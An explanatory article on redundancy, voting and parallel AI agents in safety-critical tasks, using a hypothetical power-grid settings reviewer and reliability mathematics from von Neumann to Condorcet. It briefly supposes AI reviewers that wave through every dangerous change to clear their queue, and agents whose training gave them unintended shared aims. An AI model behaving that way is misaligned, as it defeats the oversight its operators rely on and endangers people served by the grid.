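# Redundancy and parallel AI agents in safety-critical tasks, compared with a single agent pursuing one plan

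## What it means to run an AI task in parallel

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that a single failure doesn't have to stop the whole system. Airliners have more than one engine, and hospitals keep generators for power cuts. Companies now give long tasks to AI agents, which are software systems built on language models that plan and act with little supervision, and developers have applied the same idea to them. Several agents do a job that one could have done, check each other's work, or try different approaches. The appeal is obvious when a mistake would be serious, but it is less clear whether the approach works. The agents can all be wrong about the same case, misunderstand one another, or each leave a problem for the others to deal with. If training gave one of them aims its developers never intended, it may well have given the others the same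 aims. Whether extra agents add more protection than these failures take away depends heavily on what "several agents" means in the particular case.

### Models, instances, agents and plans

A model is a trained neural network, stored as a large file of numbers that a computer uses to continue a text. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and its own context. The context is all the text that copy has to work from, including the task, the documents it has opened, and the results of its earlier steps. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once. They all use the same numbers, so they share every tendency the model acquired in training, but their contexts may differ. Word choice is also usually partly random, so two instances with identical contexts can still give different answers.

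An agent is an instance with tools and a loop. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, the mark of an agent is that the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. (In what Anthropic calls a workflow, a programmer has fixed the path in advance.) Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a formal version. Their agent has a model that does the reasoning, a set of possible tool actions, a memory, and a decision rule π that maps the history so far to the next action. At each step *t*:

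$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

A single agent works in a loop. It chooses an action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t$, receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment $E$, and appends both to the history before choosing again. An early mistake therefore stays in the history on which every later decision is based. Kim and colleagues still class a system as single-agent if the agent is told to check its own work, because the check happens inside the same loop.

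A plan is a sequence of steps for reaching a goal. The number of plans can vary independently of the number of agents. One agent can consider five plans before choosing one, and a thousand agents can divide the work of a single plan.

### A reviewer for a power grid

Protection systems on power grids can illustrate the differences. These devices watch the current on a line and cut the line off when they detect a fault such as a short circuit. Engineers choose each device's settings, such as how much current counts as a fault and how long to wait before tripping. A bad setting can leave a real fault connected or black out a healthy line. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, tracks misoperations, the incidents in which protection systems fail to perform as they should. According to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations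 in 2024, while failed or malfunctioning relays caused 14%. The overall misoperation rate was 4.55%, the lowest in five years, but WECC still treats the problem as critical because one misoperation can cascade into a wider loss of supply.

Suppose a grid operator uses an AI agent to review people's proposed changes to control settings before they are applied to the live grid. For each proposal, the agent looks up the present settings, runs a simulation, reads the result, and approves or rejects the change. Suppose also that, working alone, the agent wrongly approves 10% of dangerous changes and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones.

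These illustrative figures keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody measured them on a real system, and an operator would presumably insist on a much better reviewer. They also don't show whether the 10% consists of random slips, which another look would probably catch, or of particular changes that fool the agent every time, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Four arrangements that share a name

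Almost any expansion of this set-up would count as "multi-agent". Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) complain in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* that the term "obscures more than it reveals", since it covers both a pair of agents and fifty agents organised into reviewing committees. They would rather sort systems by where errors get caught. For the question of redundancy, it helps to look first at which agent does which job.

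The operator could run several copies of the reviewer, give each the same proposal, and combine the verdicts. Anthropic calls this pattern "voting", and one of its examples is a code review in which several differently worded prompts each look for vulnerabilities. A stricter version is *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Identical AI components do the same task, and the system accepts a result only when they agree. A human operator can review the cases where they disagree. CSIRO cites Tesla's driver-assistance computer, which has two AI chips and acts on their consensus, and lists higher running costs and the time needed to reach agreement as drawbacks. Copies are a good defence against a chip that breaks, but they may not protect against a misjudgement that training built into every copy.

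The operator could also use different models for the same job, replacing two of three copies with models from other companies. The task stays the same and the verdicts must still be combined, but the reviewers no longer share one training history. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compare relying on one provider to hiring all of a firm's staff from a single institution. They expect different model families to have different weak spots and so miss different things, which researchers can test.

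A team that divides one task differs from a redundant team. One instance might check a proposed setting against the electrical limits of the line, another against the settings of neighbouring devices, and another against the maintenance schedule. Anthropic calls this "sectioning". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a case in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The task consisted of 60 statements to prove. The lead had instructions to split the work and hand out the parts, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and log what they had finished. This coordination was partly meant to stop agents from duplicating each other's work, whereas redundancy consists of duplicated work. The protection against error came from Lean, a programming language in which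 a computer checks every step of a proof, while the large number of agents made the work faster.

Finally, agents can pursue different plans at the same time. If a power line is overloaded, for example, one agent might work on rerouting electricity, another on raising output at a plant nearer the demand, and a third on getting large customers to cut their use. The agents share a goal, but each has its own method and subtasks.

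Which of these is redundancy? The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which standardises the vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the word in Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015) as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". A note adds that the extra means can be deliberately different, to make it less likely that they fail in the same way. So redundancy belongs to a function, and counting agents does not settle whether a system has it. Copies of the reviewer qualify, and so do different models, provided something compares their answers. That proviso has teeth. In the design that Kim and colleagues call "Independent", several agents work in isolation and an aggregator strings their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so a right answer has no way to displace a wrong one. (The same authors also measure a "redundancy rate", by which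 they mean how similar the agents' outputs are. That is a separate idea.)

The team of specialised checkers is not redundant. If a proposal is dangerous because of how it interacts with neighbouring devices, only one of the three agents is checking for that, and the other two would not help even if they made no mistakes. Parallel plans are redundant if any one of them would fix the overload and they can proceed without interfering with each other, which is far from certain on a shared grid.

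Real systems mix these arrangements. When one agent writes and another reviews, they divide the labour, but both can catch mistakes. The system is redundant only for catching errors, so if the writer crashes, no work gets done.

### Series, parallel and standby

Reliability engineers describe such structures by which parts have to work for the whole to work. In a series system, every part must work. An example is an old string of Christmas lights in which the current runs through each bulb in turn, so one dead bulb darkens the whole string. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, from the US standards institute NIST, sets out this model, which assumes that parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the system. The chance that everything works is then the product of the chances for each part, which falls quickly as parts are added. Twenty steps that each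 go right 99% of the time will all go right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A single agent working through a long plan is roughly a series system, and so is a team whose every contribution has to be correct. The fit is only rough because agents notice and repair some of their mistakes.

A parallel system needs only one working part, while a series system needs all of them. Someone with an early train who sets two alarm clocks oversleeps only if both fail. Other systems need some minimum number of working parts, an arrangement called *m out of n redundancy* (IEC Electropedia, 2015). A majority vote among three reviewers is an example, since two have to be right. The same agents can also be in parallel for one purpose and in series for another. If any one of three reviewers can block a change, they are in parallel for stopping a dangerous change, because one alert reviewer is enough,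 and in series for approving a safe one, because all three have to get it right.

A standby backup sits idle until the main part fails. IALA's *Standby redundancy*, from a dictionary of marine navigation aids, defines the alternative as being switched on "upon failure of the primary means". IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2025) covers cold, warm and hot standby, which differ in how ready the backup is to take over, as well as designs in which both devices run all the time. Standby works only if somebody or something notices the failure. An AI agent that has crashed is easy to notice, and a fresh instance can replace it within seconds. But a wrongful approval looks just like a correct one, so nothing about it would prompt anyone to switch to the backup. Protecting against errors of judgement therefore generally requires the extra agents to work from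 the start.

The last term, single point of failure, means one part whose failure is enough to bring down the system. The IEC defines such an event in Electropedia's *single-point failure* (2015). If both alarm clocks run off the same wall socket, one blown fuse stops both. Similarly, three AI reviewers may all consult one simulation of the grid, or one small program may collect their votes, and an error in either place undoes all three reviews. A shared weakness can also be a gap in what all the agents learned. Engineers call any failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

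### The case for one agent and the case for several

The case for one agent is mostly about context. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, imagines splitting the job of cloning the video game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. Yan argues that giving every agent the full task doesn't fix this, because every action involves small unwritten decisions, and agents that can't see each other's work will make them differently. An agent working alone in one continuous thread can draw on its own earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that agents sharing a job have to compress what they know to pass it on, and some of it gets lost. Anthropic's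 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use one another like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers. On the grid, a setting that is safe by itself may be dangerous in combination with a change made yesterday, and a reviewer that handled both is well placed to notice. Using one agent also makes responsibility clearer, because if a bad change gets through, one agent approved it and investigators have one record to read.

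The case for several agents starts from the fact that a lone agent is the only judge of its own work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues observe that it checks itself with the same blind spots that produced the mistake, and that no sensible organisation lets one employee both prepare and certify its critical work. Within a year, Yan had come to agree in part. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition's review agent finds on average two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe, and that it does best when it starts with none of the writer's context. Without that context, it has to reason backwards from the code, and it can question an instruction that the writer followed. It also has less text to read, which helps because models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. Yan still wants only one agent to make the changes, with the others giving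 advice. A second grid reviewer that had never seen the engineer's reassuring cover note might likewise question what the note claimed. With several reviewers and a sensible rule for combining their verdicts, no single error decides the outcome. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use a model from accident research in which each layer of defence is a slice of Swiss cheese with its own holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

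## How backup and voting reduce failure when errors are independent

Layers of defence protect well only if they fail on different cases. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a case makes the next reviewer neither more nor less likely to make it too. AI agents often violate this assumption, and shared causes of error can undo much of the gain. The independent case is still a useful starting point because it shows how much extra agents could add under ideal conditions.

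### Backups and majorities

Suppose each grid reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous change with probability $p$, and any one reviewer can block it. The change gets through only if all $n$ of them miss it, and for independent events the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) = p^n$$

With the illustrative 10% error rate, two reviewers let through 1% of dangerous changes and three let through 0.1%. Even a poor reviewer that misses 90% of dangerous changes still catches a tenth of those that all the others miss. However, any one reviewer can also block a safe change.

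A majority vote among three fails in two ways. Exactly two reviewers may be wrong, which can happen with three different pairs, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$. Or all three may be wrong, with probability $p^3$. Adding these gives

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The example reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of safe changes, and the vote cuts that rate to 2.8% as well. Five reviewers would bring both rates down to about 0.9%.

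| One reviewer wrong | All three wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% |

Voting helps most when each reviewer is already reliable. If three independent reviewers each err 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about 34 times less often than a single reviewer. At a 10% error rate, the improvement is less than fourfold, and at 50% voting makes no difference. Above 50%, voting increases the error rate because the majority is more likely to be wrong than right. Three reviewers who each err 60% of the time reach a wrong majority almost 65% of the time, and a larger panel would err even more often.

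### When the voter can fail

All of this assumes that something counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956). He asked whether anyone could build a reliable machine from parts that all sometimes fail, including the parts that check the others.

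His parts, which he called organs, are simple switches that each give the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$ whenever they act. Without correction, a long chain of them eventually outputs noise. One of his examples is a memory loop that stores a single yes or no by circulating it. If the loop errs on 1% of its cycles, the stored answer is right only about 57% of the time after 100 cycles. Gács (1986), working on the same problem, concluded more generally that information held during a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

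Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and feed their outputs to a majority organ. Say each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails:

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

For the three grid reviewers, a voter that errs 1% of the time raises the panel's error from 2.8% to 3.7%. If the voter errs more than about 7.6% of the time, the operator would do better with a single reviewer. However good the copies are, $\eta^*$ cannot fall below $\varepsilon$, because the voter acts last and its error can make the final answer wrong. The choice of voter therefore matters a lot for AI agents. A few lines of ordinary code that tally "approve" and "reject" will almost never miscount. A language model that reads three long reviews and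 writes a verdict adds another fallible reviewer at the final step.

A long computation needs voting at many stages, and von Neumann showed that the error then settles at a low level only if $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth. Above that, it approaches one half whatever its starting value. The limit is lower for an organ doing real work, because the one-sixth figure assumes that the voter's three inputs are copies of one signal, while a working organ combines different signals whose errors add up. His full construction required $\varepsilon$ below 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of organs for each additional step in the longest chain, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ organs, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

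His second design, multiplexing, replaces the single output line with a bundle of many lines that carry each message together. The message is "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a "restoring organ" reduces the errors in the bundle. In its simplest form, it sorts the lines into random groups of three and takes a majority vote in each, which would cut the share of wrong lines from 20% to about 10%. The random grouping matters because otherwise lines that descend from the same faulty line would end up voting together.

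With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in roughly 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in two or three out of ten billion. No single component inside the machine can ruin the result, but whatever reads the bundle at the end still has to work. The amount of hardware required was absurd for the time. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need every line multiplied 14,000 times to run for eight hours between errors. He also acknowledged that assuming a constant, independent error rate was unrealistic, and that malfunctions in a real network would depend on its state and on one another.

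### Three units that stay broken

Engineers call the two-out-of-three design triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for computers that nobody could repair during use, such as those in space. Von Neumann's organs recover after an error, but in this analysis a part that breaks stays broken.

Assume a constant failure rate, so that a unit with mean life $M$ still works at time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/M}$. Putting this into the majority formula, written for success instead of failure, gives the chance that the triplicated system still works:

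$$R(t) = 3e^{-2t/M} - 2e^{-3t/M}$$

The mean life is the area under this curve, $\tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{2}{3}M = \tfrac{5}{6}M$, so three units with a perfect voter last, on average, only five sixths as long as one unit alone. Adding the average times between failures gives the same result more quickly. With three units running, the first failure comes after $M/3$ on average, and with two left, the next comes $M/2$ later. The system has then lost its majority, even though the third unit may still work.

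The triplicated system has a shorter average life than a single unit, but it is less likely to fail early. After a tenth of a unit's mean life, a single unit has failed with probability 9.5% and the triplicated system with probability 2.5%. The advantage lasts until about 0.69 of the mean life, when each unit has a 50% chance of having failed. After that, the single unit is safer. For a short flight, the chance of failure during the flight therefore matters more than the mean life. If the flight lasts ten hours and units last 10,000 hours on average, triplication reduces that chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 330,000.

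For longer missions, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed splitting the computer into modules and triplicating each module along with its voter. The voters can then correct an error in one module before it combines with an error in another. In their example, the mission lasts as long as the computer's mean life, and an ordinary machine survives it 37% of the time. With perfect voters, splitting the computer into 60 modules raises the survival rate to 95%. With voters that each survive the mission 99.9% of the time, the best design has about 1,000 modules and survives 98.8% of the time. Splitting it further lowers the survival rate because the voters start to cause more failures than they prevent. They concluded that redundancy can greatly improve a system that is already reliable but is "of little use" for one that is unreliable to begin with.

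The reliability calculation changes when failed units can be replaced. A NASA design document describes spaceborne computers that keep unpowered spares and switch one in when they detect a permanent fault, which restores the lost vote. AI agents don't wear out, but a mistake in an agent's history stays there, much like a permanent hardware fault. It can be repaired easily by starting a fresh instance with a clean context, provided the mistake isn't in the material passed to the new instance.

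### Condorcet's jury

The same mathematics is much older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, applied it to groups of people choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each of $n$ voters (an odd number) is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

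Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each voter's probability of being right, $q$, is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added and approaches 1. For $n = 3$, the two-out-of-three formula gives this probability. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a panel of three, 75% in a panel of eleven and about 98% in a panel of 101. These gains depend on premises that are easy to violate.

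Majority voting reduces errors only if each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a dangerous grid change comes with a reassuring cover note that has a 60% chance of misleading each reviewer, independently of the others. A panel of 101 will then approve the change about 98% of the time, because adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to give whichever answer each reviewer is more likely to give. This is true even if the same reviewers are excellent at judging ordinary changes.

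Errors are not independent if, for example, three reviewers reason flawlessly from the same simulation, and it wrongly shows 10% of dangerous changes as safe. The reviewers will always agree, and the panel will approve that 10%, just as a single reviewer would. Adding 98 more reviewers would increase the cost without reducing the error rate.

The theorem also assumes that everyone votes for the answer they believe is correct. If two of the three reviewers can identify every dangerous change but care only about clearing the queue, they will approve everything. The panel will then let through every dangerous change, however the third reviewer votes.

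Condorcet's voters have two options, but many questions have one right answer and lots of wrong ones. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a mathematical model of when multi-agent systems help, points out that wrong votes may then split among several answers. The right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more.

### A million steps without an error

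*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to language models. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed. Much of this is due to the number of moves required. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right will on average make about a thousand errors in a million moves, and a single error is enough to fail the task.

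MAKER splits the task into the smallest possible pieces, so each agent makes a single move. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. This way, no agent has to keep track of a long history.

Several instances answer each step, and the system keeps asking for new answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. Suppose a vote is right with probability $p$ and, as a worst case, all wrong votes go to a single rival. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the rival wins. The winner always has exactly $k$ more votes than the loser, so the two outcomes have odds of $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$. Writing $r = (1-p)/p$ for the odds that a single vote is wrong, this gives

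$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1 + r^k}$$

and for all $s$ steps

$$P(\text{all right}) = \frac{1}{(1 + r^k)^s}$$

With $p$ = 99.9% on the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of a perfect run is effectively zero if the first answer is accepted ($k = 1$), about 35% with $k = 2$, and 99.9% with $k = 3$. Each extra vote of margin makes a wrong step roughly a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs only one more vote of margin. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

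This approach depends on dividing the task into small pieces. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves before a vote, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and the wrong answers would rarely match each other. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. Lyons and Vanderkulk had similar reasons for voting on modules instead of whole computers.

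Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with $k = 3$. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and most steps needed only three votes.

Errors were independent enough for voting to work, partly because MAKER filtered out some answers. In a preliminary test, the team ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Many of these errors occurred in very long or badly formatted answers. Past about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and has the model generate a new one, which removed some of the shared errors.

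One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team printed, the model read a peg upside down, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and made an illegal move. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so their votes were counted separately. The right answer eventually won. If the model had favoured one wrong answer over the right one on any step, the run would have failed, and extra votes would only have made failure more certain.

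### Why the puzzle suits the method

The Towers of Hanoi has several properties that most tasks lack. Meyerson and colleagues put the full strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to carry it out. Each step has one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. The team also knew the solution in advance, which let them measure $p$ before choosing $k$.

The handover between agents matters as much as the vote. Anchan and Sen show that a million-step task succeeds only if the vote's failure rate and the loss at each handover are both around one in a million or lower. Voting can achieve the required failure rate, but it doesn't reduce handover loss. In the puzzle, the next agent needs only a list of which disks are on which pegs, so almost nothing is lost. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, much was lost because nobody wrote down the decisions that mattered.

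Voting is harder to apply to open-ended work. If three agents propose three ways to relieve an overloaded power line, their proposals won't match word for word, so something has to judge whether any two are the same plan in substance. That judge can make mistakes, like the voters von Neumann worried about. The number of steps may be unknown, and some steps will be far harder than others. Voting on each step also can't fix a bad plan, because it only helps the agents carry out that plan correctly.

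*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of other people's results, distinguishes two kinds of error. Slips of reasoning tend to vary between attempts, so a vote can remove them, but a gap in the model's knowledge produces the same error every time. The paper cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues expect no such gain on questions of pure recall, and they have no way of telling in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

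Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test tasks where the agents must also find the steps. In a small experiment, agents proposed ways to break up a multiplication, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system then solved the parts. It got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the same model working alone. Multiplication has an exact answer, and other work can sometimes use an exact external test. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes wrote their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which checked it. A grid operator can use such tests for part of a review, such as reading a relay's present setting or checking a number against a limit. No such test can show whether the change as a whole is wise, so the operator has to hope that the reviewers are usually right and that their errors are independent.

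## Choosing between missed dangers and wrongful actions

Adding reviewers can make a system worse even when their errors are independent. A voting rule that almost eliminates approvals of dangerous changes can cause many more rejections of safe ones, and vice versa.

An operator with three independent grid reviewers, each with the same 10% error rates as before, could apply a change when any one of them approves it, when a majority does, or only when all three do.

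| Rule | Dangerous changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If one approval is enough, a dangerous change is blocked only when all three reviewers catch it, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9³). The other 27.1% get through. Requiring unanimous approval reverses the two error rates, so 27.1% of safe changes are blocked. This imbalance grows with the size of the panel, and ten reviewers who must all agree would block 65% of safe changes. Only the majority rule brings both error rates below those of a single reviewer.

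Grid engineers have long dealt with this trade-off. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines "dependability" as the certainty that a protection system will act correctly when it should, and "security" as the certainty that it won't act when it shouldn't. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) warns that redundancy makes failures to act rarer but wrongful actions more likely, because each added system can also trip by mistake. Jacobs, Summers and colleagues, in *Next-Generation Relay Voting Scheme Design Leveraging Consensus Algorithms*, note that engineers who care most about dependability let either of two relays cut a line, while those who care most about security require two out of two or two out of three to agree.

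In an example of an industrial shutdown system from *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, adding a second device that can shut the plant down by itself cuts the chance of failing to act when needed from 3.3% to 0.14%. It also doubles the rate of needless shutdowns. Requiring both devices to agree makes needless shutdowns rarer but doubles dangerous failures to act, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*.

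### What each mistake costs

The best rule depends on how often changes are dangerous and on what each mistake costs. Let $d$ be the share of proposals that are dangerous, $C_A$ the cost of a wrongful approval and $C_R$ the cost of a wrongful rejection. The expected cost per proposal is

$$L = d\,C_A\,P(\text{wrongful approval}) + (1-d)\,C_R\,P(\text{wrongful rejection})$$

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. A majority vote then lets through about 3 dangerous changes and blocks about 25 safe ones, while requiring unanimous approval lets through 0.1 and blocks 244. Switching from majority to unanimity adds 81 wrongful rejections for every wrongful approval it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than 81 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That is probably true for a change that could black out a city, but it may not be for one that could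 at worst trip one lightly used line.

Treating the votes as evidence gives the same figure. Before the vote, the odds that a proposal is safe are 9 to 1. A two-to-one vote in favour raises them to 81 to 1, and the operator has to decide whether that is good enough. If only 10 in 1,000 proposals are dangerous, the odds after the same vote are 891 to 1. Requiring a unanimous vote is then much harder to justify, although each dangerous change would do just as much damage.

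An operator can also send split votes to a person. With these reviewers, 270 of every 1,000 proposals would produce a split. The agents would decide the other 730, wrongly approving 0.1 and wrongly rejecting 0.9 on average. The overall error rate would then depend mostly on how accurately people judged the split cases.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Requiring unanimity looks safest when one agent's "no" leaves the system in a safe state. A chemical plant can usually shut down, and a grid operator can usually keep yesterday's relay settings for another day. But some systems can't stop safely. A power grid has to keep supply and demand balanced, and failing to act when a line is overloaded also carries risk.

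The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, for example, began when high-voltage lines touched trees in Ohio. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* that investigators concluded the problem remained manageable for about three and a half hours. The utility FirstEnergy might have averted the wider failure by cutting its load around Cleveland and Akron. Instead, the failures began to cascade at 4:06 p.m., spread across much of the region within seven minutes, and shut down 263 power plants in all.

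Suppose that three AI agents had to agree unanimously before anyone could make such an emergency cut. If each independently rejected 10% of necessary cuts by mistake, the panel would block 27.1% of them and delay the rest while it collected votes. A unanimity rule protects well against bad settings, but here it would hinder the action needed to prevent a cascade.

Letting any one agent order the cut risks needless power cuts, because every check by every agent could produce a false alarm. If three agents check the grid every five minutes, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check, they would cause about six needless cuts a week. NERC notes that major disturbances have involved both kinds of protection failure. An operator therefore needs different rules for different actions. One agent might be allowed to make a small, reversible adjustment, while a large cut might need two of the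 three agents to agree within a fixed time, with a default action already chosen in case the agents don't answer.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same choice in organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) observe that people who evaluate projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. How an organisation arranges its evaluators determines how these errors combine. They compare two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a first evaluator approves it and then a second does too. In a polyarchy, either evaluator can launch a project, so the second can still approve one that the first rejects. A polyarchy resembles a market in which an inventor rejected by one firm can try its competitor.

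If each evaluator independently approves a given project with probability $p$, the hierarchy accepts it with probability $p^2$ and the polyarchy with probability $2p - p^2$. The difference is $2p(1-p)$, which is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which does better depends on what is in the pool. Let a share $\alpha$ of projects be good, each worth $z_1$, and let each bad one lose $z_2$. If evaluators approve good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$, the polyarchy is better when

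$$\alpha z_1\,p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha) z_2\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

For the grid reviewers, $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.1, so the two products $p(1-p)$ are equal and cancel. The polyarchy is therefore better exactly when approving every proposal would do more good than harm. Mostly useful, low-risk proposals favour letting either reviewer approve, but a few potentially catastrophic ones among them favour the hierarchy.

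The two arrangements also differ in how much work they take. With 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are dangerous, the second reviewer in a hierarchy reads the 820 that the first approved, while in a polyarchy it reads only the 180 that the first rejected. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees, asking how large they should be and how much agreement they should require when evaluation uses resources.

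Half of those 180 proposals are dangerous, a much higher share than in the original pool. In the hierarchy, only 10 of the 820 proposals that reach the second reviewer are dangerous. A second reviewer in a polyarchy should therefore be stricter than it would be working alone, because its approval matters only when another reviewer has already rejected the proposal.

### The unilateralist's curse

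A polyarchy with many members becomes more prone to wrongful action as it grows, even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Their argument rests on these premises:

1. Several agents can each take some action, regardless of whether the others agree, and the action would significantly affect the others.
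2. Every agent cares only about the common good. The value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it.
3. Each agent estimates that value with some random error. The errors are independent and, in the basic model, don't lean towards optimism or pessimism.
4. Each agent acts if, and only if, its own estimate is positive.

If the action is in fact harmful, it still happens whenever at least one agent overestimates it badly enough. With $N$ agents that each have probability $p$ of making this mistake, the chance is

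$$P(\text{someone acts}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If ten well-meaning agents each have an independent 5% chance of judging a harmful act good, and any one of them can act alone, the act will be carried out about 40% of the time. The most optimistic agent determines the outcome, and that agent's error tends to grow with the size of the group. In Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows because the result follows the middle of the group. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

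Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but one landowner was enough. Thomas Austin released them in 1859, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm. Similarly, if a company gives ten AI agents the power to change live grid settings, any one of them can make a harmful change alone. The third premise may hold only partly for copies of one model, though. If all ten agents misjudged the same 5% of harmful acts, the harmful act would happen 5% of the time, not 40%.

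Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an action needs everyone's cooperation and any one agent can block it. For example, each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so the group acts too rarely rather than too often. Requiring unanimous approval on the grid has the same effect.

Their general remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this situation should become less likely to act or veto alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They offer several ways to do this. One is for agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. That often helps, but it takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes the sharing is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists disagree about publishing a recipe for a pathogen. Agents may also still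 disagree after a full discussion.

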